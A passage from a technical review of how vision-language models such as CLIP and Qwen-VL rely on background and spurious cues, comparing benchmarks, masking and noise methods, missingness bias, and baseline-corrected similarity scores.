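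To find out whether the encoder or the language model was responsible, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of Qwen2-VL's patch embeddings. On Hard ImageNet, these classifiers had an average gap of 8.2 points between photographs with strong and weak cues, close to the full model's. The encoder alone can therefore produce a bias of this size. However, the classifiers' gaps for individual classes correlated only weakly with the full model's (0.25), so the language model or the classifiers' training must also matter.

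### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* from 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 15 models they then tested.

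| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's score on the original photographs is low by construction. The other models' scores are more informative, since accuracy below chance means that they tended to choose the same wrong answers. The last column is a weak control because ordinary questions differ from the selected ones in many ways. The generated pictures without the cue would be a better control, but the main comparison leaves them out. With only ten pictures per version, a model that gets half of them right with or without the cue would show a fall of at least 30 points about 13% of the time by chance, so a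 few of the 124 cues may have little effect.

About 70% of these cues are visually dominant objects or objects that often accompany the wrong answer. A smaller category consists of background cues, such as a nearby lake that leads a model to answer that a person is wet.

An earlier benchmark, *MM-SpuBench* (2024), has 2,400 multiple-choice questions on photographs that CLIP misclassified. On the questions about misleading backgrounds, GPT-4V scored 83.6%, Claude 3 Opus 80.4% and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 34.2%, while guessing would be expected to score 25%. The benchmark has no version of each photograph without the misleading background, so an error could also come from an object that is hard to see. The scores also do not show that GPT-4V depends less on backgrounds than CLIP, because GPT-4V had four options to choose from and CLIP had already failed on these photographs. *ReactBench*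 (2026) uses edited photographs instead. A language model writes an instruction for an image editor to remove one of two things that usually go together, such as the wheels of a skateboard.

### What an object on grey reveals about its scene

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig tested how much a picture still reveals about the scene after the background is removed to isolate the object. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, including kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts, and replaced everything around each object with grey. They asked LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5 14B to choose the scene from the eight options, say whether it was indoors or outdoors, and identify the object.

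| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA, full picture | LLaVA, object on grey | InternVL, full picture | InternVL, object on grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 96.2 | 58.6 | 97.0 | 53.4 |
| Object | 62 | 71 | 91 | 76 |

Random guessing would score 12.5% in each row. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable, since a chair may come from a bedroom or a living room. When Vilas and colleagues counted any scene where the object appeared in their dataset as correct, accuracy rose to about 85% for both models. When shown only the object, LLaVA correctly distinguished indoors from outdoors 93.8% of the time, and InternVL did so 85.0% of the time.

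Objects found mainly in one kind of scene were the most informative about the scene. With object size and frequency held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in how specific an object was to one kind of scene roughly doubled the odds that a model chose the correct scene. Even when they chose the wrong object, LLaVA chose the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0% of the time.

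Deleting the background's pixels therefore does not remove all knowledge of context. A stove on a grey background still suggests a kitchen, and a model could use that association when deciding what the object is. Accuracy on object-only images measures recognition without visible surroundings, which may still rely on more than the object's shape and texture. The association need not come from pictures, since the language models underlying LLaVA and InternVL chose an acceptable scene 79% and 94% of the time, respectively, when given only the object's name.

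Vilas and colleagues did not test CLIP, but CLIP also learns to associate objects with scenes, so the same caution probably applies. If a text mentions a kitchen, its similarity to an image of a stove on a grey background may stay high, so a small drop after removing the background would not prove that the text matches only core features.

The object row of the table also shows that removing the background helped LLaVA and hurt InternVL. The full photographs contain several objects and the question did not specify one, so some of LLaVA's gain may come from the edit making clear which object to name.

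### Instructions to ignore the background

Unlike CLIP, a multimodal language model can take an instruction about which evidence to use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, and a large CLIP model, ViT-bigG/14, on the same pictures. The prompt for Qwen3-VL included the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 70.6% for Qwen3-VL and 31.5% for CLIP. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as desert and snow, CLIP scored 5 to 7 points higher than Qwen3-VL in all six versions of the test.

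The reversal suggests that much of Qwen3-VL's lead on Waterbirds comes from the unusual classes. A model that can reason about which species live on water has an advantage there that it lacks with corgis and bulldogs. Roder and Schweighofer report that Qwen3-VL's performance dropped significantly without the instruction, but they do not say by how much.

Explaining the classes does not remove the background's influence. Hosseini and colleagues listed the kinds of waterbird in their question and gave no instruction about backgrounds. The Qwen model they tested correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land and 64.0% of landbirds on water.

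Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a warning by asking models to describe any potentially misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. Accuracy on the original SpuriVerse photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2 11B and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 25.0% and did not help the other two. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two points, which suggests that the models did not improve just by rejecting their first choice. Doing so would help on the SpuriVerse questions, where the first choice is usually the tempting wrong answer, but would lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

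Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL on generated pictures with misleading cues raised its accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues infer that models rely on such cues for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. The model may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in its fine-tuning data.

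Warnings worked less well with yes/no questions. Hosseini and colleagues tried a general warning about misleading background features and a specific one that named the strongest cue for the object. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Pictures | No warning | General warning | Cue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | object without cue | 91.9 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | cue without object | 9.5 | 16.4 | 4.8 |
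| Llama-3.2 | object without cue | 84.7 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | cue without object | 11.0 | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | object without cue | 85.2 | 91.2 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | cue without object | 12.5 | 24.6 | 9.5 |

The general warning increased false reports in all three models. It also included instructions to describe every object and not to ignore real ones, which may have encouraged the models to answer "yes". Naming the cue reduced false reports, by half for Qwen2-VL, but lowered detection of real objects by up to three points. Hosseini and colleagues are right that neither warning removes the dependence on cues, though the specific one helped Qwen2-VL more than their overall verdict suggests. The specific warning also requires knowing the cue beforehand, and they identified each cue from the same photographs they then used to test the warning.

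## How the method of removal changes the result

Llama-3.2 reported absent objects more often when Hosseini and colleagues painted the objects black than when they deleted the objects' patches. The photographs and questions were the same, so the difference came from the edit. Removing content can also leave traces of it and add something new to the image, but the paired test is meant to measure only the effect of losing the content.

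### What each method leaves behind and adds

| Method | Takes away | Can leave | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | colour and texture | the region's outline | a uniform shape with sharp edges |
| Blur | fine detail | rough colours and shapes | an out-of-focus area |
| Noise | some detail | most of the content, if the noise is weak | grain |
| Another real background | the original scene | a fringe of it around the object | evidence for other classes, mismatched light and scale |
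| Inpainting | the region's content | shadows and reflections outside the mask | invented content, sometimes the object itself |
| Cropping | everything outside a rectangle | background inside the rectangle | a larger and more central object |
| Blocking patches in the model | the patches under the mask | whatever other patches already hold about them | nothing visible, but fewer patches than in training |

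Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, find no clear justification for treating any fill for a removed region as neutral. Black is popular because an input of zero seems to carry no information, but many objects are black. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares three other fills. The dataset's average colour hardly changes pixels already close to it. Random values destroy the layout of a large region more effectively. Both tend to add abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Blurring avoids this, but a blurred region may still be recognisable.

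Another limitation of weak edits is that a model may tolerate slight blur or noise in a region it relies on heavily, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) note in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

A real background looks natural, but cutting and pasting introduces artifacts, so Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds with same-class ones on ImageNet-9. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 76.3% with random backgrounds, and about 70% of that fall also occurred with same-class ones. Some of the same-class drop may still come from lost context, since the backgrounds for a class as broad as "dog" include both sofas and beaches. The particular background matters too. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class.

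Inpainting avoids obvious holes, but the generator fills the gap with content that fits the rest of the picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone masks a dog's snout, the most likely completion may be another snout. The edited picture then still contains the feature, so the test underestimates how much the score depends on it.

### Edited pictures are unlike the training pictures

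A score may fall after an edit simply because the model was not trained on pictures like the edited one. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares 16 pixels wide and blacked out an increasing number of squares. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

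Balasubramanian and Feizi compared covering parts of an image with black or grey squares to their own method, layer masking, which computes each layer of the network from the uncovered area only, after extending the edge of that area with averages of neighbouring values. Averaged over all the fractions they removed, ResNet-50's accuracy was 18% with black squares, 24% with grey squares and 58% with layer masking. The effect of removal order confirms that the fill causes much of the drop in accuracy. Removing the most relevant squares first should lower accuracy more than removing squares at random, but with black squares it lowered accuracy less, to an average of 34%. The most relevant squares usually form one block, whereas scattered squares look like a maze.

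Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they process a picture as a set of patches. When Jain and colleagues deleted patches from the input to a small ViT, the model mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Training the ResNet on pictures with half the squares missing also reduced the bias, but the retrained model is different from the one being tested.

CLIP also has trouble with masked pictures. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied systems that outline the regions of a picture, crop the picture to each region, blank out the rest of the crop, and use CLIP to name what remains. The average intersection-over-union across 150 categories was 20.1% with perfect outlines and ordinary CLIP, compared with 66.5% with imperfect outlines and perfect naming.

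Liang and colleagues blame the blank areas, which produce patch embeddings that never arise from natural pictures. Replacing those embeddings with trained ones improved the results significantly without changing CLIP's weights. This supports their explanation, although the trained embeddings may also have adapted CLIP to the task. Missing context also contributes to the 20.1%, because a piece of wall or floor is hard to name without the room around it. In Malik and colleagues' tests, CLIP models still recognised 65% of ImageNet objects with the background masked, down from 79%. CLIP did worse when Liang and colleagues made the crop more natural by leaving the background inside the rectangle visible, perhaps because it was less clear which thing to name.

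More recent work on medical images shows how misleading the bias can be. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a ViT that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking:

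$$\text{bias}=\sum_{y}P_{\text{masked}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

If a model answers "healthy" for 50% of the original scans and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. The bias is zero when masking doesn't change the proportion of each answer.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on how much of the picture is missing. In Hard ImageNet, removing the background blanks out far more of the picture than removing the object does. The unfamiliar look of blanked-out images may therefore have exaggerated the drops that Li and colleagues measured without the background, which were 31.1% for default prompts and 10.3% for concept descriptions. It is a poor explanation for the 55.6% drop in the descriptions' scores when only the object was removed.

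As a remedy, Sridhar and colleagues propose leaving the model as it is and transforming its class scores $z$ into $Wz+b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen so that the answer for a masked picture matches the answer for the original. This often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining, which suggests that the distortion is fairly superficial. They did not test CLIP. The correction would also be risky in a paired test, because fitting it on pictures without backgrounds would remove the real effect of losing the background along with the artefact.

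### The outline can reveal the object

Painting an object black along its exact edge leaves a silhouette. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how much such outlines help a ResNet-50. In photographs that the model classified correctly, they covered the labelled object with a mask. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and covered the photograph with the rearranged mask, which has the same area but not the object's shape. If the outline helps the model, accuracy with the intact mask should be unusually high compared with accuracy with the rearranged one.

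With intact masks, average accuracy was lowest for layer masking and higher for black and grey fills, but with rearranged masks it was highest for layer masking. The difference was especially clear for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are often black or grey. For T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with a shirt-shaped hole than with a rearranged mask, even though the rearranged mask presumably left some of the shirt visible.

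Rearranging the mask uncovers some of the object, so the difference in accuracy for a single fill reflects both the outline and the uncovered parts. Comparing fills is more reliable because the same parts are visible each time. The experiment used an ordinary classifier, but CLIP probably responds to outlines too. This may be how Malik and colleagues' models identified some masked objects against textured backgrounds.

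The fill colour can also make the test underestimate the model's use of the background. With a black fill, the ResNet often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. The surroundings may have been enough to identify the bird, but the black fill suggested a different one. Training with grey patches made a ResNet much more robust to grey fills, but the model still relied on the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths.

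The same problem affects tests of heat maps, which delete the pixels that a map marks as important. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class by itself and seriously distort the result. The area's position can also reveal the class, for instance if the objects of one class are always on the left. Researchers still have to control for this leakage of class information, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a separate evaluation designed to limit it.

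A rectangular cover hides the object's outline, but it doesn't work when it would also hide the context being tested. For example, testing whether a model recognises sunglasses from the face behind them requires leaving the nose and ears visible.

### Shadows, reflections and the edge of the mask

A mask has to assign every pixel to the object or the background, but some pixels don't clearly belong to either. A tight mask around a ship leaves its reflection, an upside-down ship, in the background-only image. A looser mask removes the reflection along with some of the water. Similarly, if the mask for a baseball player leaves out the bat, the bat counts as background. If the score then drops when the bat is removed, the drop looks like reliance on context.

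If the mask used to remove the object is too tight, part of the object remains and the score seems less dependent on it than it is. If the mask is too loose, it also removes some of the background, so the score seems more dependent on the object than it is. In the object-only image, a loose mask keeps some of the background, which makes the score seem less dependent on the background than it is.

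Small masking errors matter most for small objects. If an object measures 40 by 40 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, a margin of 5 pixels on every side enlarges the masked area from 1,600 to 2,500 pixels, so 36% of it is background. For a ski 6 pixels wide, a margin of 3 pixels on each side doubles the area. Human annotators also differ by more than a pixel or two. The average intersection-over-union in Moayeri and colleagues' quality checks for Hard ImageNet was 0.76. For two masks of equal size, about 14% of each would lie outside the other.

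In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) show how much the choice of mask can change accuracy. They cut out ImageNet objects, once with a rectangular bounding box and once with an outline from Segment Anything, and pasted them into scenes from which they had removed the original objects by inpainting. At the largest object size, ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier, scored as follows:

| Background | Cut out as a rectangle (%) | Cut out along the outline (%) |
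|---|---|---|
| Object's own scene | 79.8 | 67.8 |
| Random scene | 67.4 | 42.9 |

Fatima and colleagues attribute the lower scores to inaccurate outlines, especially for small, thin objects such as insects. But the rectangles also include some of the object's original surroundings, which should help most when the rest of the scene is misleading. The difference between the two versions is indeed twice as large on random scenes. However, missing legs or antennae might also lower scores more on random scenes, so the figures are consistent with both explanations.

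When removing objects from the scenes, the researchers instead expanded the masks before inpainting so that the objects' edges would not affect the fill.

Blocking patches inside a model is less precise than editing pixels. With patches 32 pixels wide, the 40-pixel object touches at least four patches, and removing them deletes 4,096 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, it touches at least nine, and removing them deletes 2,304 pixels. Removing only the patches that lie entirely inside the mask instead leaves the object's edge in the picture. Liang and colleagues treated a patch as blank only if the mask covered all of it, because they considered the pixels along the boundary crucial for recognition.

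### Adding noise instead of removing the region

Noise disturbs a region without replacing it, so the picture stays closer to the images the model was trained on. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used this approach with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, dog and truck, with a mask for each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy, repeating this ten times for each test picture at each of seven noise levels.

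Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

RFS is positive when noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background. For example, a hypothetical model scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. The average is 0.7, so the RFS is $0.2/(2\times0.3)\approx0.33$. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average, in this case between 100% and 40%. Dividing by it makes models with different overall resistance to noise easier to compare. A second model that scores 40% and 60% has the same 20-point difference but an RFS of only 0.2, because an average of 50% allows a difference of up to 100 points.

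Contrastively trained models had a lower RFS than models trained on labels, among both ResNets and vision transformers. The study included two contrastive methods, CLIP and SimCLR, which teach a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. SimCLR's pairs are altered copies of the same picture. SimCLR is better evidence about the effect of the training method, because it used the same ImageNet pictures as the standard ResNets, while CLIP's different training data could explain its result.

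ResNets trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors had the lowest values. Greying out the backgrounds completely gave a partly similar ranking, and accuracy fell most for these ResNets and SimCLR.

These results concern CLIP's image embeddings, not its zero-shot answers, because Moayeri and colleagues added a final layer to every model and trained it on RIVAL10's labels. All the models then scored at least 90% on clean pictures. Models were on average more sensitive to the object than to the background, though ships were a frequent exception, so a lower RFS does not mean that the background mattered more. The RFS of vision transformers also rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed fairly stable.

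In the later Hard ImageNet study, Moayeri and colleagues measured the RFS of a ResNet-50 and a DeiT and found that it was much lower than on RIVAL10 and often negative. For example, a model that scores 50% with noise on the object and 40% with noise on the background has an RFS of about −0.11.

The small objects in Hard ImageNet could by themselves produce a low RFS, because equal noise on every pixel puts far more total noise into a large background than into a hockey puck. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also fixed the total amount of noise, which makes it stronger on each pixel of a small object. The RFS was still mostly lower than on RIVAL10, except in models with a newly trained final layer at low noise levels, where the two datasets gave similar values. Object size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although no way of adding noise treats small and large regions equally in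 every respect.

### Object size and position

Cropping to an object or pasting it somewhere else can change its size and position, and both affect recognition. Fatima and colleagues varied the two separately by placing objects at three sizes in the centre or top right corner of a scene 224 pixels wide, using either the object's own inpainted scene or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of a ViT pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet, which scored 81.9% on unedited pictures.

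| Object width | Own scene, centre (%) | Own scene, corner (%) | Random scene, centre (%) | Random scene, corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 44.8 | 39.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 84 pixels | 63.7 | 58.8 | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| 112 pixels | 71.3 | 70.5 | 46.4 | 47.9 |

A random scene lowered accuracy by 35% for the largest centred objects and by 84% for the smallest. Object size can therefore determine whether the same model seems moderately or almost completely dependent on the background. Moving an object to the corner made much less difference, at most about five points.

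A smaller object leaves more of the misleading background visible and has fewer pixels to identify it, and the test does not show how much each change contributes to the size effect. Testing an object-only image at each size would help to separate the two effects. Position may matter more for CLIP without further training, since *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) identifies a bias towards the image centre in CLIP and related models.

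If the object in the edited picture is twice as wide as in the original, the change in score reflects both the loss of the background and the benefit of a closer view. Keeping the object at its original size and position avoids this.

### Objects also affect the score for a scene

Removing an object can lower the score of a text that describes only the surroundings. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, tested CLIP on photographs with descriptions such as "the picture is shot in a baseball field". They used grey boxes to mask the one, two or three objects most typical of the scene. The probability that CLIP assigned to the scene description fell steadily as they masked more objects.

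Cafagna and colleagues conclude that CLIP uses objects to recognise scenes, which is plausible because an oven is good evidence of a kitchen. But each additional object they covered also added a grey box to the image, so some of the trend could be missingness bias, meaning a response to the boxes themselves. Covering less typical parts of the scene with boxes of the same size would show how much of the trend is due to this bias.

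In another test, they had CLIP choose between a description of the scene and a caption that named objects, then masked objects in the image that the caption mentioned. On one dataset, masking reduced how often CLIP chose the scene description from 44.4% to 25.1%, as they expected, but on the other it increased from 4.3% to 28.8%.

The steady decline is a reason to interpret the paired test cautiously when a text mentions a place. If removing the beam lowers the score for "a balance beam in a gymnasium", part of the drop may come from the word "gymnasium", because the room looks less like a gymnasium without its equipment.

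### Removal inside the model has to come early

Blocking patches avoids having to choose what to fill the region with, but the effect depends on the layer where blocking starts. Agarwal and colleagues blocked a region in every layer, and Hosseini and colleagues deleted a region's patches before the encoder. If blocking starts in a later layer, other parts of the network may already contain information about the region.

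Ruiqi Wang and Mingming Lu measured this spread in *Inference Dynamics*. They ran a classifier on a picture and on a copy without a particular cue, such as the original background of a Waterbirds picture. At one layer, they replaced the internal states at the cue's position with those from the copy, and then let the network finish. If $z$ is the score of the class that the model originally predicted, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes at layer $l$ is

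$$W_l=\frac{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{replaced at }l}}{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{cue removed}}}$$

Suppose the class scores 9 with the cue and 6 without it. If replacing the states in an early layer lowers the score to 6.3, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 8.7, $W_l$ is 0.1, and most of the cue's effect remains after its local states are replaced.

Wang and Lu define lock-in as the point after which $W_l$ stays low. They tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading scenes and nearby objects. Both models were trained on ImageNet, and neither was CLIP. Lock-in occurred for 86% to 93% of the cues, at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In a 12-layer ViT, 57% is about the seventh layer. In most cases, the differences between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's position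 before the replacement stopped working.

This result is partly due to the ViT's architecture. A ViT usually classifies from a summary embedding, which the replacement does not change, so replacing patches after they have last passed information to that embedding cannot affect the answer. CLIP's ViTs also have a summary embedding, so very late removal must fail in them too, although the effect of removal may weaken at a different depth. The ResNet has no summary embedding and still showed lock-in at a median depth of 61% on Waterbirds, which is better evidence that the information spreads across the picture.

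Wang and Lu also used their results to correct classifiers. On Waterbirds, removing the cue from the picture itself raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%. Replacing the cue's states inside the network, at a pre-lock-in layer chosen for each picture, gave 93.8% worst-group accuracy and 97.2% on birds with matching backgrounds. An intermediate layer may be best for improving a classifier's answers, but blocking a region from the first layer is safer for measuring what a model does without it, because some of the region's information may have spread long before lock-in.

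Removing an object after the encoder has finished can still work when a later model receives the patch embeddings directly. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's patch embeddings at this stage, and LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 listed the object much less often. Their language models take the patch embeddings as input, so replacing them removes much of the information available to the models.

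## Choosing the score and running the test

The measured effect of an edit depends on the choice of score, even when the edit removes exactly the right pixels. The relative score change divides by the original affinity, which treats zero as the score of a picture unrelated to the text. CLIP usually gives unrelated pictures and texts a score above zero, so the formula understates how much of the match an edit destroys. It also uses only one text, while a classifier compares several.

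### The score of an unrelated picture

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP ViT-B/32 to rate image captions. Cosine similarity can be as low as −1, but they saw no negative values in four collections of captions, and the values generally ranged from about zero to 0.4. They warned that larger CLIP models might have a different range.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, report figures that give a rough average for unrelated pairs. They embedded 5,000 captioned COCO photographs with CLIP and found the images in one region of the embedding space and the texts in another. They named this separation the modality gap. Two images had an average similarity of 0.47 and two texts 0.51, so each kind of embedding lies in a fairly narrow cone. The distance between the average image embedding $m_I$ and the average text embedding $m_T$ was 0.82. Because every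 embedding has length one, the average similarity of two images is almost exactly $\lVert m_I\rVert^2$, and the same goes for texts. Therefore

$$0.82^2=\lVert m_I\rVert^2+\lVert m_T\rVert^2-2\langle m_I,m_T\rangle\approx 0.47+0.51-2\langle m_I,m_T\rangle$$

and $\langle m_I,m_T\rangle\approx 0.15$. This is also the average affinity over every pairing of an image with a text, and nearly all of those pairings are mismatched. The calculation assumes that the three figures describe the same embeddings, which seems likely since all of them come from CLIP and 5,000 COCO examples.

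Training does not push this number towards zero, because CLIP's loss depends only on differences between the image-text similarities in a batch. Adding 0.15 to all of them would leave the loss unchanged.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues think that random initial weights place the two encoders' outputs in different cones, and that training preserves the separation. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to the contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including the temperature, too little training and flawed training data. The paired test can be run without settling this, because it requires only the size of the baseline.

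The size of this baseline varies between models, so anyone running the test has to measure it for the model they use. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) also used CLIP on COCO and found an average similarity of about zero between images and texts, compared with about 0.3 among images and among texts. *Variational Adapter for Cross-modal Similarity Representation* (2026) reported average image-text similarities of −0.058 and −0.043 for two training losses, over COCO pairs of which only about one in 5,000 was a true match. A gap between image and text embeddings can exist with any of these baselines, because the baseline depends on the angle between the two average embeddings as well as on their distance.

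### Correcting the relative change

Let $s$ be the original affinity, $s'$ the affinity after the edit, and $b$ the baseline affinity of the text. The corrected change is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{s'-s}{s-b}$$

A value of −100% means the edited picture matches the text no better than an unrelated picture does. When $b=0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary relative change.

Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) made the same correction to a different kind of score in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*. They gave each photograph the caption of a similar photograph and recorded how far various measures of image-text agreement fell. Those measures are not zero for randomly paired captions either, so they subtracted the random value before computing the share lost.

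The table applies the correction to the mean affinities that Li and colleagues measured on Hard ImageNet with and without the object or its background. The baselines are illustrative because Li and colleagues did not report any.

| Text and edit | $b=0$ | $b=0.05$ | $b=0.10$ | $b=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, background removed | −31.1% | −36.3% | −43.7% | −54.7% |
| Default prompt, object removed | −1.9% | −2.2% | −2.7% | −3.3% |
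| Concept description, background removed | −10.3% | −12.6% | −16.4% | −23.5% |
| Concept description, object removed | −55.6% | −68.5% | −89.2% | −127.6% |

At a baseline of 0.10, the description loses nearly nine tenths of its match when the object is removed, compared with just over half according to the published figure. The order of the four results is the same in every column. For a single text, the baseline can't change the order because both edits have the same denominator. Removing the background lowers the default prompt's score about 16 times as much as removing the object, whatever the baseline.

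The −127.6% figure would mean that photographs without the object match its description worse than unrelated photographs do. This is possible but unlikely as an average, so the baseline for these descriptions is probably not much above 0.12.

Comparisons between texts are less reliable, because each text has its own baseline score. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, ranked prompt templates by their CLIP scores. Templates containing the word "person" ranked near the top for ImageNet and for a dataset of scenes, though neither task is about people. They suggest this is because such words were common in CLIP's training data and because many of the test photographs include people. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) describes a similar problem in searching driving photographs. The range of scores differed between search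 texts such as "road" and "sky", regardless of how well the photographs matched, so no fixed threshold worked for all of them.

For Hard ImageNet, the baselines would have to be very unequal to reverse the comparison. If the default prompts have a baseline of 0.10, the descriptions would need a baseline above 0.20 for losing the background to affect them as much. The descriptions averaged only 0.118 on photographs without the object.

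Measuring $b$ takes little work. A text's average affinity with many images equals its affinity with their average embedding, which one can compute once and reuse for every text. Allingham and colleagues found 20,000 web images from LAION-400M sufficient for their purpose. They also subtracted each prompt's average over the test photographs, which would be a mistake here. An average over photographs of gymnasiums already includes whatever the gymnasium adds to the score for "balance beam", which is the effect the test should detect. The baseline images should show neither the object nor its usual surroundings. *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) scores photographs against captions of other photographs, which gives a general reference level but not the baseline of one particular text.

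The corrected formula becomes unstable when $s$ is close to $b$. With a baseline of 0.10, a fall from 0.13 to 0.10 counts as −100%, although the score changed by only 0.03, which could be noise. It is safer to compute the percentage from class averages than from single photographs, and to report the raw difference $s'-s$ next to it.

### Why the prediction depends on the margin

Correcting the baseline gives a better measure of one text's match, but a zero-shot prediction depends on the margin. For a photograph $x$ of class $y$, this is

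$$M(x)=A(x,t_y)-\max_{c\neq y}A(x,t_c)$$

and the prediction is right when the margin is positive. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, work out when a change in scores overturns a correct prediction. If $\delta_y$ is the change in the correct class's affinity and $\delta_c$ the change in a rival's, the rival overtakes it when

$$\delta_c-\delta_y> A(x,t_y)-A(x,t_c)$$

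In an invented example, someone removes the backgrounds from two photographs of red foxes. One fox was photographed in dry scrub, which suits a coyote, and the other in a garden, which does not. "Coyote" is the closest competing label for both photographs.

| Photograph | "red fox" | "coyote" | Margin | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in scrub | 0.290 | 0.280 | +0.010 | red fox |
| Same, background removed | 0.250 | 0.200 | +0.050 | red fox |
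| Fox in a garden | 0.270 | 0.260 | +0.010 | red fox |
| Same, background removed | 0.268 | 0.275 | −0.007 | coyote |

Removing the scrub lowers the affinity with "red fox" by 14%, or 21% after correcting for a baseline of 0.10, but it lowers the affinity with "coyote" even more. With two classes and a temperature of 0.01, the probability of "red fox" therefore rises from 0.73 to 0.99, although either percentage on its own would suggest that the fox had become harder to recognise.

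Removing the garden lowers the affinity with "red fox" by less than 1%, so a paired test on that text alone would find almost no dependence on the background. But removing it also raises the score for "coyote" by 0.015, and the prediction changes.

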